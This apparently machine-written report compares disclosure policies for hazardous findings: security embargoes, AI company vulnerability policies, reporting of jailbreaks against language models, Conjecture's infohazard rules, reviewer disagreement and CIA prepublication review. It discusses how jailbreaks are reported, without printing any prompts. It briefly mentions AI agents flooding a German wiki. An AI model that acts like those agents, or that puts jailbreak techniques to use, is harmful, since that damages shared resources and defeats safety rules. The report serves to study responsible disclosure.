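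Flake's guess was close, and the security firm Matasano, which knew the real details, posted a confirmation on its blog the same day. *Kaminsky DNS Flaw Details Leaked Accidentally* (Prince, 2008) reports that the firm took the post down and apologised, noting that "it takes only seconds for Internet publications to spread". People could still find the post through a Google search, and a mailing-list user had caught a copy in a feed reader. That user wrote in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008) that Flake's guess had been incomplete and Matasano had supplied the missing parts. The details were out 13 days into an embargo meant to last 30, according to CircleID.

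Every day of delay gave administrators time to install the fix, although Flake was right that silence does not stop a capable criminal from thinking the problem through. If the mailing-list account is correct, attackers learned more from the confirmation than from the guess, which is why the model clause earlier in this report covers confirming a finding.

The confirmation seems to have been an accident. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, told other DNS specialists that the post was apparently a draft prepared for August that somebody had published by mistake. A policy should therefore forbid loading an embargoed draft into a live publishing system before release day; the draft can be kept in an ordinary file until then.

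Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in the processors inside most computers and phones, show why a long embargo with many participants is hard to keep. A researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, led the discovery in June 2017, according to MediaPost (2018). Google and the other companies involved planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but Google (2018) went public on 3 January because press reports and speculation among researchers had raised "the risk of exploitation". Neowin's *Google's Project Zero team discovered processor security flaw, sought fixes* reports that academics who had also found the flaws released two papers.

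The embargo had lasted about seven months, so losing the last six days was a modest failure, but its length increased the risk of a leak. Suppose ten organisations know a secret, and each has a 1% chance per month of accidentally revealing something. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, over three months and 1 − 0.99^70, or about 50%, over seven. The 1% is a guess, but the chance of a leak rises with both the number of organisations and the number of months.

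Google was able to publish a list of affected products and the status of their fixes on the day it broke the embargo. An embargo agreement should name the events that end it early and the person who decides. Each participant should also have a short public warning ready from the first week.

### OpenAI's policy: private by default, with no deadline

All these cases involved a planned date, but OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) mostly avoids setting one. It covers flaws that OpenAI's engineers or AI systems find in other people's software. Separate rules cover flaws that outsiders find in OpenAI's products.

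OpenAI's staff first check that a flaw is real and affects security. They then write a report on its impact and the affected versions, with steps to reproduce it where possible. Before the report goes out, a security engineer reviews it if an automated system found the flaw, or a second engineer does if an engineer found it. Reviewers check the report's accuracy, reproducibility and quality, not whether publishing it could cause harm.

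At OpenAI, a programme manager keeps records and deals with the software's maker. Staff normally contact the maker through a private security email address or a private report on the code-hosting site GitHub. They avoid public trackers by default, since an entry there would disclose the flaw. Within the company, only people on a restricted mailing list see the correspondence.

OpenAI's policy usually requires the maker's explicit consent before the company discloses a flaw publicly. OpenAI can go ahead without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if the maker cannot be reached or has not acted diligently, or if the law requires disclosure. It can also do so when disclosure is essential to protect itself, its users, other people or the public interest. The policy restricts public disclosure in general and lists no formats, so an engineer could not reasonably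 treat a conference remark as exempt.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls the company's open-ended timelines "intentionally developer-friendly". OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix properly. That concern is fair when volunteers must fix them. But requiring the maker's consent without a deadline makes it hard to plan a talk, because conferences choose speakers months ahead and the maker may still be undecided on the day. The public-interest exception is also so broad that neither the maker nor the researcher can predict what OpenAI will do with a stalled report.

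### Policies with deadlines

Every report Project Zero sends to a maker includes a notice that the report will become public after 90 days if there is no fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a fix arrives sooner, the report becomes public 30 days after the fix.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter limits for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep a 90-day deadline.

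| | OpenAI | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others |
| Full details after a fix | Usually when the maker consents | 30 days later, if the fix met the deadline | Generally 30 days later |
| If the maker does not respond | OpenAI may publish or tell others | The deadline still applies | Anthropic goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline |

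Anthropic may allow 14 more days to a maker who is making progress. If attackers are already using a flaw, it aims for a fix within seven days. Its wording on disclosure could confuse people who have to follow it. Anthropic aims to share "details" with defenders at the deadline or once a fix is out, whichever comes first, but generally waits 30 days after a fix to publish "full technical details". These promises are compatible only if the details shared with defenders are less complete. A policy should define what each kind of detail includes, so that speakers know which they may include in a talk.

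Project Zero has also been testing an early notice that discloses a flaw's existence but not its details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) describes this as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notice is meant to warn companies that build other makers' code into their products and are often slow to pick up a fix. A team that uses Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, is trying the same practice. Such a notice reveals little about a large program, which always has flaws somewhere. A notice about one chatbot would need to be equally vague, since adding only that it "leaks conversations" would suggest what to try.

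The main objection to deadlines is that they can make flaws public before anyone has fixed them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about 12%. Some of the other reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, strict deadlines would expose a lot of unfixed software. The counterargument is that AI tools make it easier for attackers to find the same flaws, so keeping them secret for a long time protects users less than it once did.

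A published deadline can also be hard to keep. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day limit. A good default for a research group is a fixed date with a short list of reasons for moving it. Co-authors can then plan their papers, posts and talks, and a maker who wants more time has to ask for it.

### Flaws in AI models fall between the rules

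Deadlines like these were designed for software bugs, and it is often unclear whether misbehaviour by an AI model counts as one. OpenAI (2025) asks people who report a security flaw in its products to keep the details private while it works on a fix. The string that exposes customers' conversations would probably qualify, because it compromises private data. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, would not qualify, and OpenAI directs reports of jailbreaks to other channels. Two researchers with similar-looking strings could therefore face different rules about when they may post them.

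Recent papers handle the gap in different ways, and *Unvalidated Trust*, a 2025 paper on weaknesses in systems built from language models, comes closest to the practice in computer security. According to the paper, the affected companies received full reports so that they could reproduce and fix the problems, while the public got cleaned-up prompts and summary results. Complete transcripts went only to the companies and, in confidence, to conference or journal reviewers. The paper also offers both groups a cryptographic fingerprint of the restricted files to confirm that they all received the same data.

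*ADVERSA* (2026) tests how safety rules hold up over long conversations. Its author notified nobody, reasoning that the successful approaches were general ones already described elsewhere, but withheld the exact prompts in case they gave attackers practical help. If the prompts are useful enough to withhold, AI companies could probably use them too, and sending them would have taken little effort. Researchers do not need to wait 90 days before publishing a known weakness, but they can still send notice.

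*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that notifying companies is not always simple. The researchers emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers, and one promised to pass the report on. OpenAI received its report through a form on 20 May and replied usefully within days. One team's experience cannot show which company is generally more responsive, but it suggests that an embargo should run from the day the researchers send the report. If it runs from the day the company acknowledges the report, an unread email can delay publication indefinitely.

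Social media is the hardest channel to fit into a timetable, because someone who finds a jailbreak while using a chatbot may never have heard of coordinated disclosure. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, link the habit of posting jailbreaks online, "sometimes irresponsibly", to confusing reporting channels. They found that even experienced AI researchers struggled to tell where to send a report. A visible reporting page could therefore prevent more early posts than a stricter rule, at least among people who would have reported the flaw if they had known how.

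Companies also discover problems in their own models, and no outsider then holds them to a disclosure date. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents had filled a German wiki. It promised a framework within weeks for reporting such behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks earlier. A European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not clearly fit either category. If a policy covers only flaws that outsiders report, the company can choose when, and in what kind of post, to describe the flaws it finds itself.

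### One report for several companies

A jailbreak may work on many companies' models, which makes a shared timetable harder to keep. If the first company to fix it publishes a blog post about it, the others lose whatever time they had left to fix their own models. The researcher has to report the jailbreak to every affected company, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

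In a survey of 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, three accepted anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. People who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public or about to be, but only Google's form and the CERT Coordination Center's had a question about this. The Center is a long-established body that helps researchers and software makers agree on disclosure.

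FLARE-AI is a proposed standard report for AI flaws that can go to several recipients at once. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter sees advice on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter fills in a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter can download the result or send it to chosen developers, government agencies and databases. By default, the system keeps no copy.

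Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions of the system on real flaws they had already found. Longpre's team has not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up fixes. Sending one report to ten companies gives them all the same starting date, but any of the ten could leak it. The reporter should set one end date for everyone and include the dates of any planned talk or preprint, so that every company knows them in advance.

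### Confidentiality terms in bug bounties

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws, usually on condition that they keep quiet for a time. These terms can override a research group's own timetable.

Anthropic tells bounty participants that it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even "the existence of" a flaw to the public or any third party until it gives written permission. Read literally, this would stop a researcher from submitting a paper to a conference, announcing a talk title, or warning another company whose model has the same flaw. The sentence sets no deadline for Anthropic's answer. Anthropic also asks participants to follow the guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme, so the rules may be less strict in practice.

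The terms are also stricter for outsiders than Anthropic's policy for its own discoveries, which lets it publish when a maker doesn't respond. Some difference is understandable, because a bounty participant has accepted an invitation and may be paid, while an open-source maintainer did not ask to be involved. Still, fairer terms would treat permission as given after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the company explains why it needs longer. They would also let researchers warn other affected companies in confidence.

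Tech Brew reported in May 2026 that companies using Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws had originally asked for confidentiality agreements, but that Anthropic had since loosened them so that important information could spread more widely among defenders.

Many jailbreak researchers will never sign bounty terms that govern publication dates. OpenAI (2026) pays for some AI-specific flaws under its public safety bounty, such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent in at least half of attempts. It excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. A researcher who finds a jailbreak outside a campaign therefore has no bounty agreement setting when a post, paper or talk may appear. The research group's own policy should set a date, which the researcher can include in the first message to the company.

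## Conversations, chat messages and shared documents

A researcher can follow a disclosure timetable and still reveal the finding in conversation. Reviewers can do little about this, because a conversation has no draft for them to read. The listener picks the subject, and the researcher answers within a second or two. In a chat channel, the researcher often doesn't know who will read a message. The channel may have forty members, including guests from other companies, and people who join later can usually read earlier messages. Reviewers can read a shared document, but people keep editing it after the review.

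Refusing to answer is also harder than it looks. Suppose the group that clones voices from three seconds of speech has left one training step out of its paper, and a listener can think of 64 published techniques that might be the missing step. Six well-chosen yes-or-no questions, answered truthfully, will identify it, because each answer halves the list. If the researcher rejects the wrong guesses but says "I can't comment" to the right one, the refusal confirms the guess. The researcher has to refuse every question about the step, including the easy ones, and few people do that naturally in a friendly conversation.

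A group therefore has to decide what its members may say, and to whom, before anyone asks. The fullest published attempt at this is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) from Conjecture, a London AI safety company founded in March 2022. "Infohazard" is short for "information hazard".

### Secret, private and public

Conjecture's policy applied to employees, interns and collaborators. The only hazard it covered was information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It excluded information that was merely bad for the company's reputation. Each project had one of three levels.

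| Level | Who could know | Where staff could discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, sometimes including outsiders | Only with people on the list |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory | With members of those groups, but never in a paper or on a public forum |
| Public | Everyone | Anywhere, with discretion |

Every secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it. Everything related to a secret project was secret too by default. If the people who knew the secret agreed in writing that a particular fact could be shared more widely, that fact became private rather than public.

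Where it could, Conjecture assigned the levels to whole projects and code repositories rather than individual ideas. The company recognised that this hid more than necessary, but it is easier to remember that a project is secret than to keep track of a hundred separate insights.

Conjecture's rules for online channels depended on who could read each channel. It treated LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers post their work, as public, along with the open channels of a Discord chat server that many of its staff used. Staff could discuss private information on Discord or Slack only in fairly small, protected spaces with a clear audience. A rule based on audience is more useful than one that names an app, because the same app can host a channel for three colleagues and another for thousands of strangers.

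Conjecture's "appointed infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, had access to every secret and private project, settled doubtful cases and helped choose each project's level. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. But a secret project could become private only if he and every project member agreed. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

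Before sharing a secret with someone new, a member had to talk to the project leader and then give everyone on the list a chance to object. The coordinator made the decision if anyone objected, and could veto the newcomer even if nobody did. The check for private information was lighter. Staff had to find out whether anyone in the listener's group already knew, explain to the listener who else had access, and tell colleagues afterwards.

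### Hints, speech and writing

Conjecture gave five examples of hazards. Three involve leaking code, a technique or a theory that makes it faster to train AI. The other two are letting outsiders know that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training, or that it is interested in using one. The technique is already public, but researchers publish far more ideas than anyone can try, so a listener can learn from a hint which one a well-informed group thinks is worth the effort. Even a single remark can therefore create the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

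The ban on hints is reasonable but hard to obey. Asking a stranger "Has anyone got this to work?" reveals interest, and so does suddenly getting excited about one poster at a conference. A group that wants this rule should limit it to a short list of techniques that staff know about, because otherwise ordinary technical conversation will break it.

Conjecture also told staff to share secret and private information aloud rather than in messages or documents when possible. The company noted that writing is more useful for coordination but leaves traces, often automatically and without the writer knowing. Its example was Google Docs, which keeps a document's editing history, so someone who deletes a dangerous paragraph and then shares the file may still be sharing the paragraph. Conjecture advised staff to share documents with other organisations only rarely, to give view-only access so that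 readers could not open the history, and to invite specific people instead of giving access to anyone with the link.

The advantage of speech has shrunk since 2022, because software now transcribes many video calls. A remark on a transcribed call leaves a searchable record, and the speaker may not know who receives it.

### Three awkward moments

Conjecture stored example scenarios alongside the policy. The scenarios were advisory, but they show how the levels were meant to work when someone had to answer immediately.

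In one example, a Conjecture employee at a conference meets a researcher from another safety organisation who asks what everyone at Conjecture is working on. The employee describes the public projects, and can also discuss a private one if the researcher belongs to a group that already has access. The employee may add that Conjecture has private and secret projects it does not discuss. Employees who are not part of any such project may say this too, because if only people on secret projects mentioned secrecy, mentioning it would identify them.

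Other advice in the same document conflicts with this. Conjecture wanted staff to be open, when asked directly, about following a policy that hides things, but it also suggested that it was usually safer to avoid implying that hazards existed. Openness seems the better choice here, because Conjecture had already disclosed that it kept secrets when it published the policy.

In the second scenario, someone at an informal coffee gathering mentions an exciting idea related to a secret project, and the employee may never get another chance to talk to them. Conjecture said the employee must not discuss the project or related ideas, because adding a person to a secret takes time, which it called "a feature and not a bug". The employee was free to find out how far the other person had got with the idea.

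That permission is doubtful. Eager questions reveal interest, which the ban on hints was supposed to prevent. The other person also shares their work without knowing why the employee wants it, and might spend months on something Conjecture had already tried. The employee would do better to exchange contact details, change the subject, and ask the coordinator the same day whether to bring the person in.

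In the third, an employee realises just after a conversation that they have let something slip. Conjecture told employees to contact the project leader and coordinator before speaking to the listeners again. This is sensible, because the listeners may not realise the remark was important until someone anxiously asks them to keep quiet. But they could post about it that evening, so the advice only works if the coordinator replies within hours. The company said it would dismiss people for deliberate leaks but be lenient about honest mistakes, which gives employees a reason to report a slip early.

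### How likely is a leak?

Conjecture kept secrets from most of its own staff and justified this with a calculation like the earlier one for embargoes. If each of *n* people independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, the probability that all of them do is *p*^*n*. The company calculated this for 30 people, and the column for five people uses the same formula.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All five do | All 30 do |
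|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with everyone in the company "will leak out". The two lower rows support this, but in the top row a leak is less likely than not. The company did not say which row was realistic, or over what period.

Access lists limit how much a leak exposes, which is a less obvious benefit than the table suggests. If 30 people are split into six secret projects of five, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping their project's secret, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 79%, the same as if all 30 shared one secret. But a leak now exposes one project instead of all six, unless it comes from the coordinator.

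The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this estimate. Colleagues share managers, tools and habits, so their lapses tend to coincide. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company has good habits, in which case each person keeps every secret with probability 99%, and a 10% chance that it has bad ones, in which case that probability is 59%. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep every secret rises from 21% to about 67%. If the company has bad habits, about 12 people would leak, compared with the one or two expected under independence.

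The formula also assumes that everyone is equally reliable. If 27 people never leak and the other three each have a 50% chance of leaking, the average chance of keeping the secret is again 95%, but the chance that nobody leaks falls to 12.5%. Such a group should worry more about who is on its access lists than about how long they are. Conjecture thought the risk was higher for people whose main project was secret, long-running or frightening, and for people whose trusted friends were not on the project.

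Finally, the calculation treats a remark to a spouse the same as a public code release. It can show that a secret is likely to leak, but not how much damage the leak would do.

### What secrecy costs

Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy was emotionally hard on its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialized mainly with colleagues, and colleagues mostly talked about their projects. Someone on a secret project could join in much less. The company thought that stress and isolation also made people more likely to break secrecy, so it considered never giving anyone only secret work, or assigning each project an emotional support person who would know its outline but not its details. It promised neither. It also said it should by default avoid employing people who found it hard to keep secrets, which could discourage someone from admitting that they were struggling.

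Conjecture advised against telling even trustworthy romantic partners about hazardous work. If one employee makes an exception, everyone else on the project has to trust that employee's judgement of their partner. If others do the same, every employee is soon relying on a dozen people they have never met.

Secrecy also harms the research. Conjecture's reasons for sharing information included avoiding duplicate projects and checking that people were doing useful work. It wrote that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food," and that their whole value came from sharing them. Two teams that cannot name their projects may run the same failed experiment, and colleagues who might have quickly spotted a mistake never hear about the work.

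Keeping things out of writing also makes leaks harder to investigate. The access document lists who knew the secret, but nobody has a record of who told what to whom. At Conjecture, the coordinator decided whether a leak was deliberate, and would often have had little evidence except people's memories.

Readers who commented under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* on LessWrong expected delay to be the main drawback. One warned that a coordinator with power over many projects but little contact with them would slow everything down, and suggested deadlines: the same day for a question about sharing private information with a particular person, two days for adding someone to a secret, and five working days for an opinion on changing a project's level. The same reader thought two people should know all the secrets, since a chief executive who is the only one to know them has nobody to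 discuss strategy with.

Another reader pointed out that a secret became harder to release as more people knew it, because all of them had to agree. Bostrom and colleagues had the same worry about giving everyone a veto. A large project could therefore be likely to leak its secret by accident but unlikely to release it on purpose. Letting one person or a majority decide would avoid this.

### How the policy worked, and whether it still applies

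Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that the policy was binding on all employees. Many people and organisations had praised it, but none had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. The company had also decided to publish faster and with less polish, while still restricting hazardous work. The retrospective does not count leaks, slips or refused requests, so it is hard to tell whether the rules prevented anything.

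In June 2023 two anonymous writers, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, published a long attack on Conjecture as part of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They described its secrecy policy as fairly standard, comparable to practice in hedge funds and classified research, but also as among the most restrictive at any AI company. Their main complaint was that it concentrated power in Leahy. Because only he could see everything, staff might not know enough to challenge the company's strategy, or even to tell whether it was making AI more dangerous. The critics conceded that they did not know how much of Conjecture's work was secret.

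They also found Conjecture's new research plan hard to judge because the company was withholding details under the policy. They suggested that it publish more unless there was a concrete hazard, in which case it could show the details to a few trusted researchers. This is a reasonable test of any secrecy policy, because a group that won't show its plan even to a few outsiders who have promised confidentiality probably has reasons besides hazard.

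Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and objected that most of the content came from discussions and documents it had shared in confidence with about 15 people who advised on grants and with the staff of a charitable fund. It argued that either someone had leaked the material to the writers or one of the writers had taken part in those discussions. The documents were apparently about funding, not hazardous research, but if Conjecture's account is right, the episode illustrates the weakness of its private level, which is that when a group of people knows something, it is hard to tell who passed it on.

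The critics doubted that the policy would last, since Leahy or the company's owners could overturn it, but the written rules changed very little. A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), uses job titles instead of names for the people who would succeed Leahy as coordinator, and no longer names the proposed outside advisers. It keeps the same levels and the same rules for moving between them.

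According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy said in 2026 that Conjecture had ended after a product pivot. He now works for ControlAI, a campaign group, and no employer is left to run Conjecture's policy. The company had asked staff and interns to sign confidentiality agreements repeating the policy. Whether these still bind anyone depends on their terms and on who inherited the company's rights. If they do, former staff could have to keep secrets that nobody has the authority to release. A policy should name someone to decide what can be released if the organisation closes.

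### Handling hazards in an open community

Leahy's earlier experience at EleutherAI helps explain why Conjecture's rules were so strict. He co-founded the volunteer group in 2020. It built openly available language models and did much of its work on a Discord server that anyone could join.

When Conjecture launched, Leahy said that EleutherAI had always weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each publication, although outsiders often assumed that it released everything. He said it would not release a model of unprecedented size or one that beat the best existing systems. He thought its members had done remarkably well at not promoting every interesting discovery. But they had struggled with hazardous information, and he saw obvious limits to how well such an open group could contain it. Members also worked on very different projects, so no one person's caution could restrain the others.

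This is one founder's favourable account of his own group. The anonymous critics were harsher, and reported that several AI safety researchers had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control. As they understood it, the founder of Stability AI, a company that went on to release powerful image generators, was active on the Discord server and recruited much of his first team there. An open chat spreads skills and contacts as well as findings, and no rule about individual messages would have prevented that.

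Leahy concluded that a good policy should make sharing deliberate rather than as difficult as possible. An open community can adopt part of this approach by agreeing that members take a worrying idea to two or three named people before mentioning it in a public channel. If a member ignores the agreement, the community can do little except remove them.

### Rules to agree in advance

For each sensitive project, a group can write a short sheet of what its members may say. For the voice-cloning project it might look like this:

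| Anyone may hear | Named people may hear | Nobody outside the project may hear |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the cleared paper, and the fact that it leaves something out | Which kinds of voice the method copies best | The missing training step, and whether a guess about it is right |

Everyone on the project needs to know the sheet well enough to use it without looking. The group keeps it as confidential as its most sensitive entry, or leaves that entry vague. These rules then apply it to four common situations:

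- **At an event**, people use answers they have rehearsed with a colleague, including one polite refusal that they give to every question about the missing step. They carry the number of someone who will reply the same day. If something slips out, they call that person before going back to the listeners.
- **In a group chat**, the channel's description states who can read it. One person approves new members, after checking that they may see the old messages. Restricted details stay out of any channel with guests, and nobody reacts to a guess, even with a thumbs-up.
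- **In a shared draft**, the author copies the cleared text into a new file instead of deleting passages from the old one. Only named people get access, which ends on a set date. Replies to comments follow the same sheet as the text.
- **On a call with an outside evaluator**, everyone signs a confidentiality agreement first, and the two sides agree which restricted facts the evaluator needs. They turn off automatic transcription. Afterwards, one person records the date, who was present and which restricted facts came up, without writing out the facts themselves.

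A reader of Conjecture's policy proposed the rehearsed answers, because colleagues can check a prepared statement for what it reveals, which nobody can do during a conversation. "I can't talk about that" is also a poor answer if a researcher has no other. A researcher who can describe the cleared results well has less need to refuse, and any refusal draws less attention.

Keeping a record of the evaluator's call avoids the worst effect of Conjecture's preference for speech over writing, which is that the group may be unable to work out later who knew what. An entry such as "12 May, two evaluators, missing step explained" is enough for this purpose and nearly useless to an attacker. The group could keep the same kind of record when it tells a new colleague about the missing step.

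The evaluator's agreement should include the model clause's exemption for reports to the authorities and let the evaluator publish an unfavourable conclusion. If the group can veto the conclusion, readers have little reason to trust a favourable one.

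## Why reviewers decide like cases differently, and what helps

Reviewers can treat the same finding differently in each format, even when a policy covers them all. Suppose the group that cloned voices describes its sensitive training step in a paper, a blog post and a slide. Two speech researchers spend a fortnight reviewing the paper and cut the step. A communications officer reads the post for tone and leaves the step in. A manager opens the slides the evening before the talk and doesn't recognise the step in a small diagram. Cutting the step from the paper then doesn't protect anyone, because attackers can get it from the post.

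The most lenient decision determines how well sensitive details are protected. If three reviewers each have an 80% chance of catching a step that should be withheld, and they judge independently, the chance that all three catch it is 0.8³, or about 51%. Uneven decisions also annoy researchers, who may stop cooperating if a colleague's post includes details they had to cut from a paper.

### Where the differences come from

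Reviewers with different jobs worry about different things. The CIA has a board that clears its officers' private writing. Internal inspectors sat in on the board's meetings, and their *Inspection Report of the Office of Public Affairs* (1981) describes arguments between the directorate that runs spies, which wanted to delete a good deal, and the agency's lawyers, who accepted only deletions they could defend in court. Current employees could also bypass the board and clear work with their own directorate, and did so 167 times in 17 months. An AI laboratory creates a similar split when scientists review its papers and the press office reviews its posts.

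Deadlines differ by format too. Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, handed in a newspaper article at 5:30 p.m. and asked for it back by noon the next day. Three officials approved it before the relevant board members had replied. Officers who knew the subject told the inspectors that the article revealed classified information. The inspectors blamed Turner's status for the lapse, but the format may also have contributed, since writers don't usually expect a book to be cleared overnight.

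Hurry can make reviewers too strict or too lenient. At the CIA, the inspectors found that reviewers under pressure tended to call passages classified on questionable grounds. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that late reviews at the 2014 NeurIPS conference were shorter and less confident but gave higher scores. The difference may be because CIA reviewers get blamed for leaks, while conference reviewers seldom get blamed for generous scores.

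Texts also change after approval, such as when a speaker adds a slide on the morning of a talk, so the final version may not be the one reviewers approved.

Reviewers can honestly disagree when criteria are vague. The model clause covers details that could "substantially help" someone do harm. A reviewer who imagines a skilled engineer may think the training step would help little, while one who imagines an ordinary fraudster may think it would help a lot.

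Finally, reviewers disagree because of the composition problem described earlier, which intelligence agencies call the mosaic effect. A reviewer who has read a group's last four posts may reasonably object to the fifth, while one who has seen only the fifth may just as reasonably clear it.

### How often reviewers disagree

The best measurements of reviewer disagreement come from two experiments at NeurIPS, though both tested judgements of scientific merit, not of hazard. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the conference's review process, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process.

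Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version of the experiment, run in 2021. They copied a random tenth of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, who did not know that another copy existed. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. In both years, the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

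The ethics flags from 2021 are closer to hazard review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The table compares each disagreement rate with the rate that random decisions would produce, with the ethics flags in the last row.

| Decision | Papers on which committees disagreed | Expected from random decisions | Improvement on chance |
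|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, 2014 | 25.9% | 37.5% | 31% |
| Acceptance, 2021 | 23.0% | 35.1% | 35% |
| Ethics flag, 2021 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 11% |

The 4.4% disagreement rate is low only because both committees left nearly every paper unflagged. Agreement on rare cases was poor elsewhere in the experiment as well. When the committees chose papers for special prominence at the conference, one picked 29 and the other 25, with three in common.

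If every ethics flag was justified and the committees worked independently, each found only about 13% of the papers that deserved a flag. But reviewers also flag papers by mistake. In 2022, NeurIPS found no apparent ethical issue in about a quarter of the flagged papers in its main track. The ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, for reviewers of language technology research, say that a substantial number of flags only point out a missing section or an incomplete checklist. If half of the 2021 flags were mistakes and the three shared ones were justified, each committee found about 27% of the papers that deserved a flag.

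That range is worrying for the illustrative laboratory described earlier, whose first pass has to spot 25% of hazards to do better than reviewing papers alone. But three shared papers are too few for a firm estimate, and most of the concerns NeurIPS recorded in 2021 were about matters such as privacy, legal compliance and research integrity, not dangerous uses.

Cortes and Lawrence also divided each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that all of the paper's reviewers saw in it, the reviewer's general strictness, and an opinion of the paper that the other reviewers didn't share. Strictness explained only about 9% of the variation in scores, and the other two parts split the rest almost equally. If hazard judgements vary in the same way, telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient will do little. They need to discuss specific cases until they agree on what counts as a hazard.

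### Government review of every format

American intelligence agencies have tried to review every format since the 1970s. A CIA regulation from 2007, quoted in FAS's *CIA on Prepublication Review* (2008), lists fiction, newspaper columns, letters to the editor, screenplays, and "internet blogs, emails, or other writings". The CIA's current rules, in *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, define publication as "any form or means of communication (including oral or electronic)" to anyone the agency has not authorised to receive the information. Their examples include speeches, presentation slides, résumés and tattoos. An officer needs clearance before showing a relative a draft about intelligence work.

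*Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the rules of four agencies at that time. *PrePublication Review* gives the estimates of a fifth, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

| Agency | What authors must submit | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Any "written, oral, electronic, or other presentation" that mentions the CIA or intelligence | 30 days, longer for long or complex work |
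| Department of Defense | Official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to it | Authors submit articles 10 working days ahead and books 30 |
| National Security Agency | Anything the author is not sure is unclassified and approved for release | 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days |
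| Defense Intelligence Agency | Articles, slides, talking points, data, charts, fiction and more | Up to 15 working days for short items, up to 20 for technical ones, about 30 to 90 for long ones |

Naming a format in a policy does not guarantee that people will submit work in that format. Of the 420 submissions the CIA's board received between 1977 and June 1981, 359 were articles or books and only 11 were speeches. Analysts often cleared talks with their own directorate instead, so more than 11 speeches were reviewed. But review could not cover the questions after a talk, and one analyst publicly discussed a change in the agency's estimate of future Soviet oil production.

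The amount of material submitted for review has grown greatly. *The "Right to Write" in the Information Age* (Rebecca H., 2016), an article in the CIA's journal, reports 42 submissions in 1977, between 200 and 400 a year from 1980 to 2003, and more than 1,800 in 2010. The figure for 2015 was 8,400, according to a draft inspector general's report cited in First Amendment Watch's *Prior Restraint*. These totals may not all count the same kinds of item. ClearanceJobs (2019) cites a 2015 CIA overview in which the average reviewer handled more than 736 pages a day, which works out to about 40 seconds a page in an eight-hour day.

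### What the courts decided

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency without submitting it for review, which broke an agreement he had made when he joined. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the agreement was a reasonable way to protect secrets and did not violate his right to free speech. It awarded the government his profits from the book. Submissions from former CIA employees rose from 47 in 1979 to 128 in 1980, and the agency's inspectors thought the case probably caused the increase.

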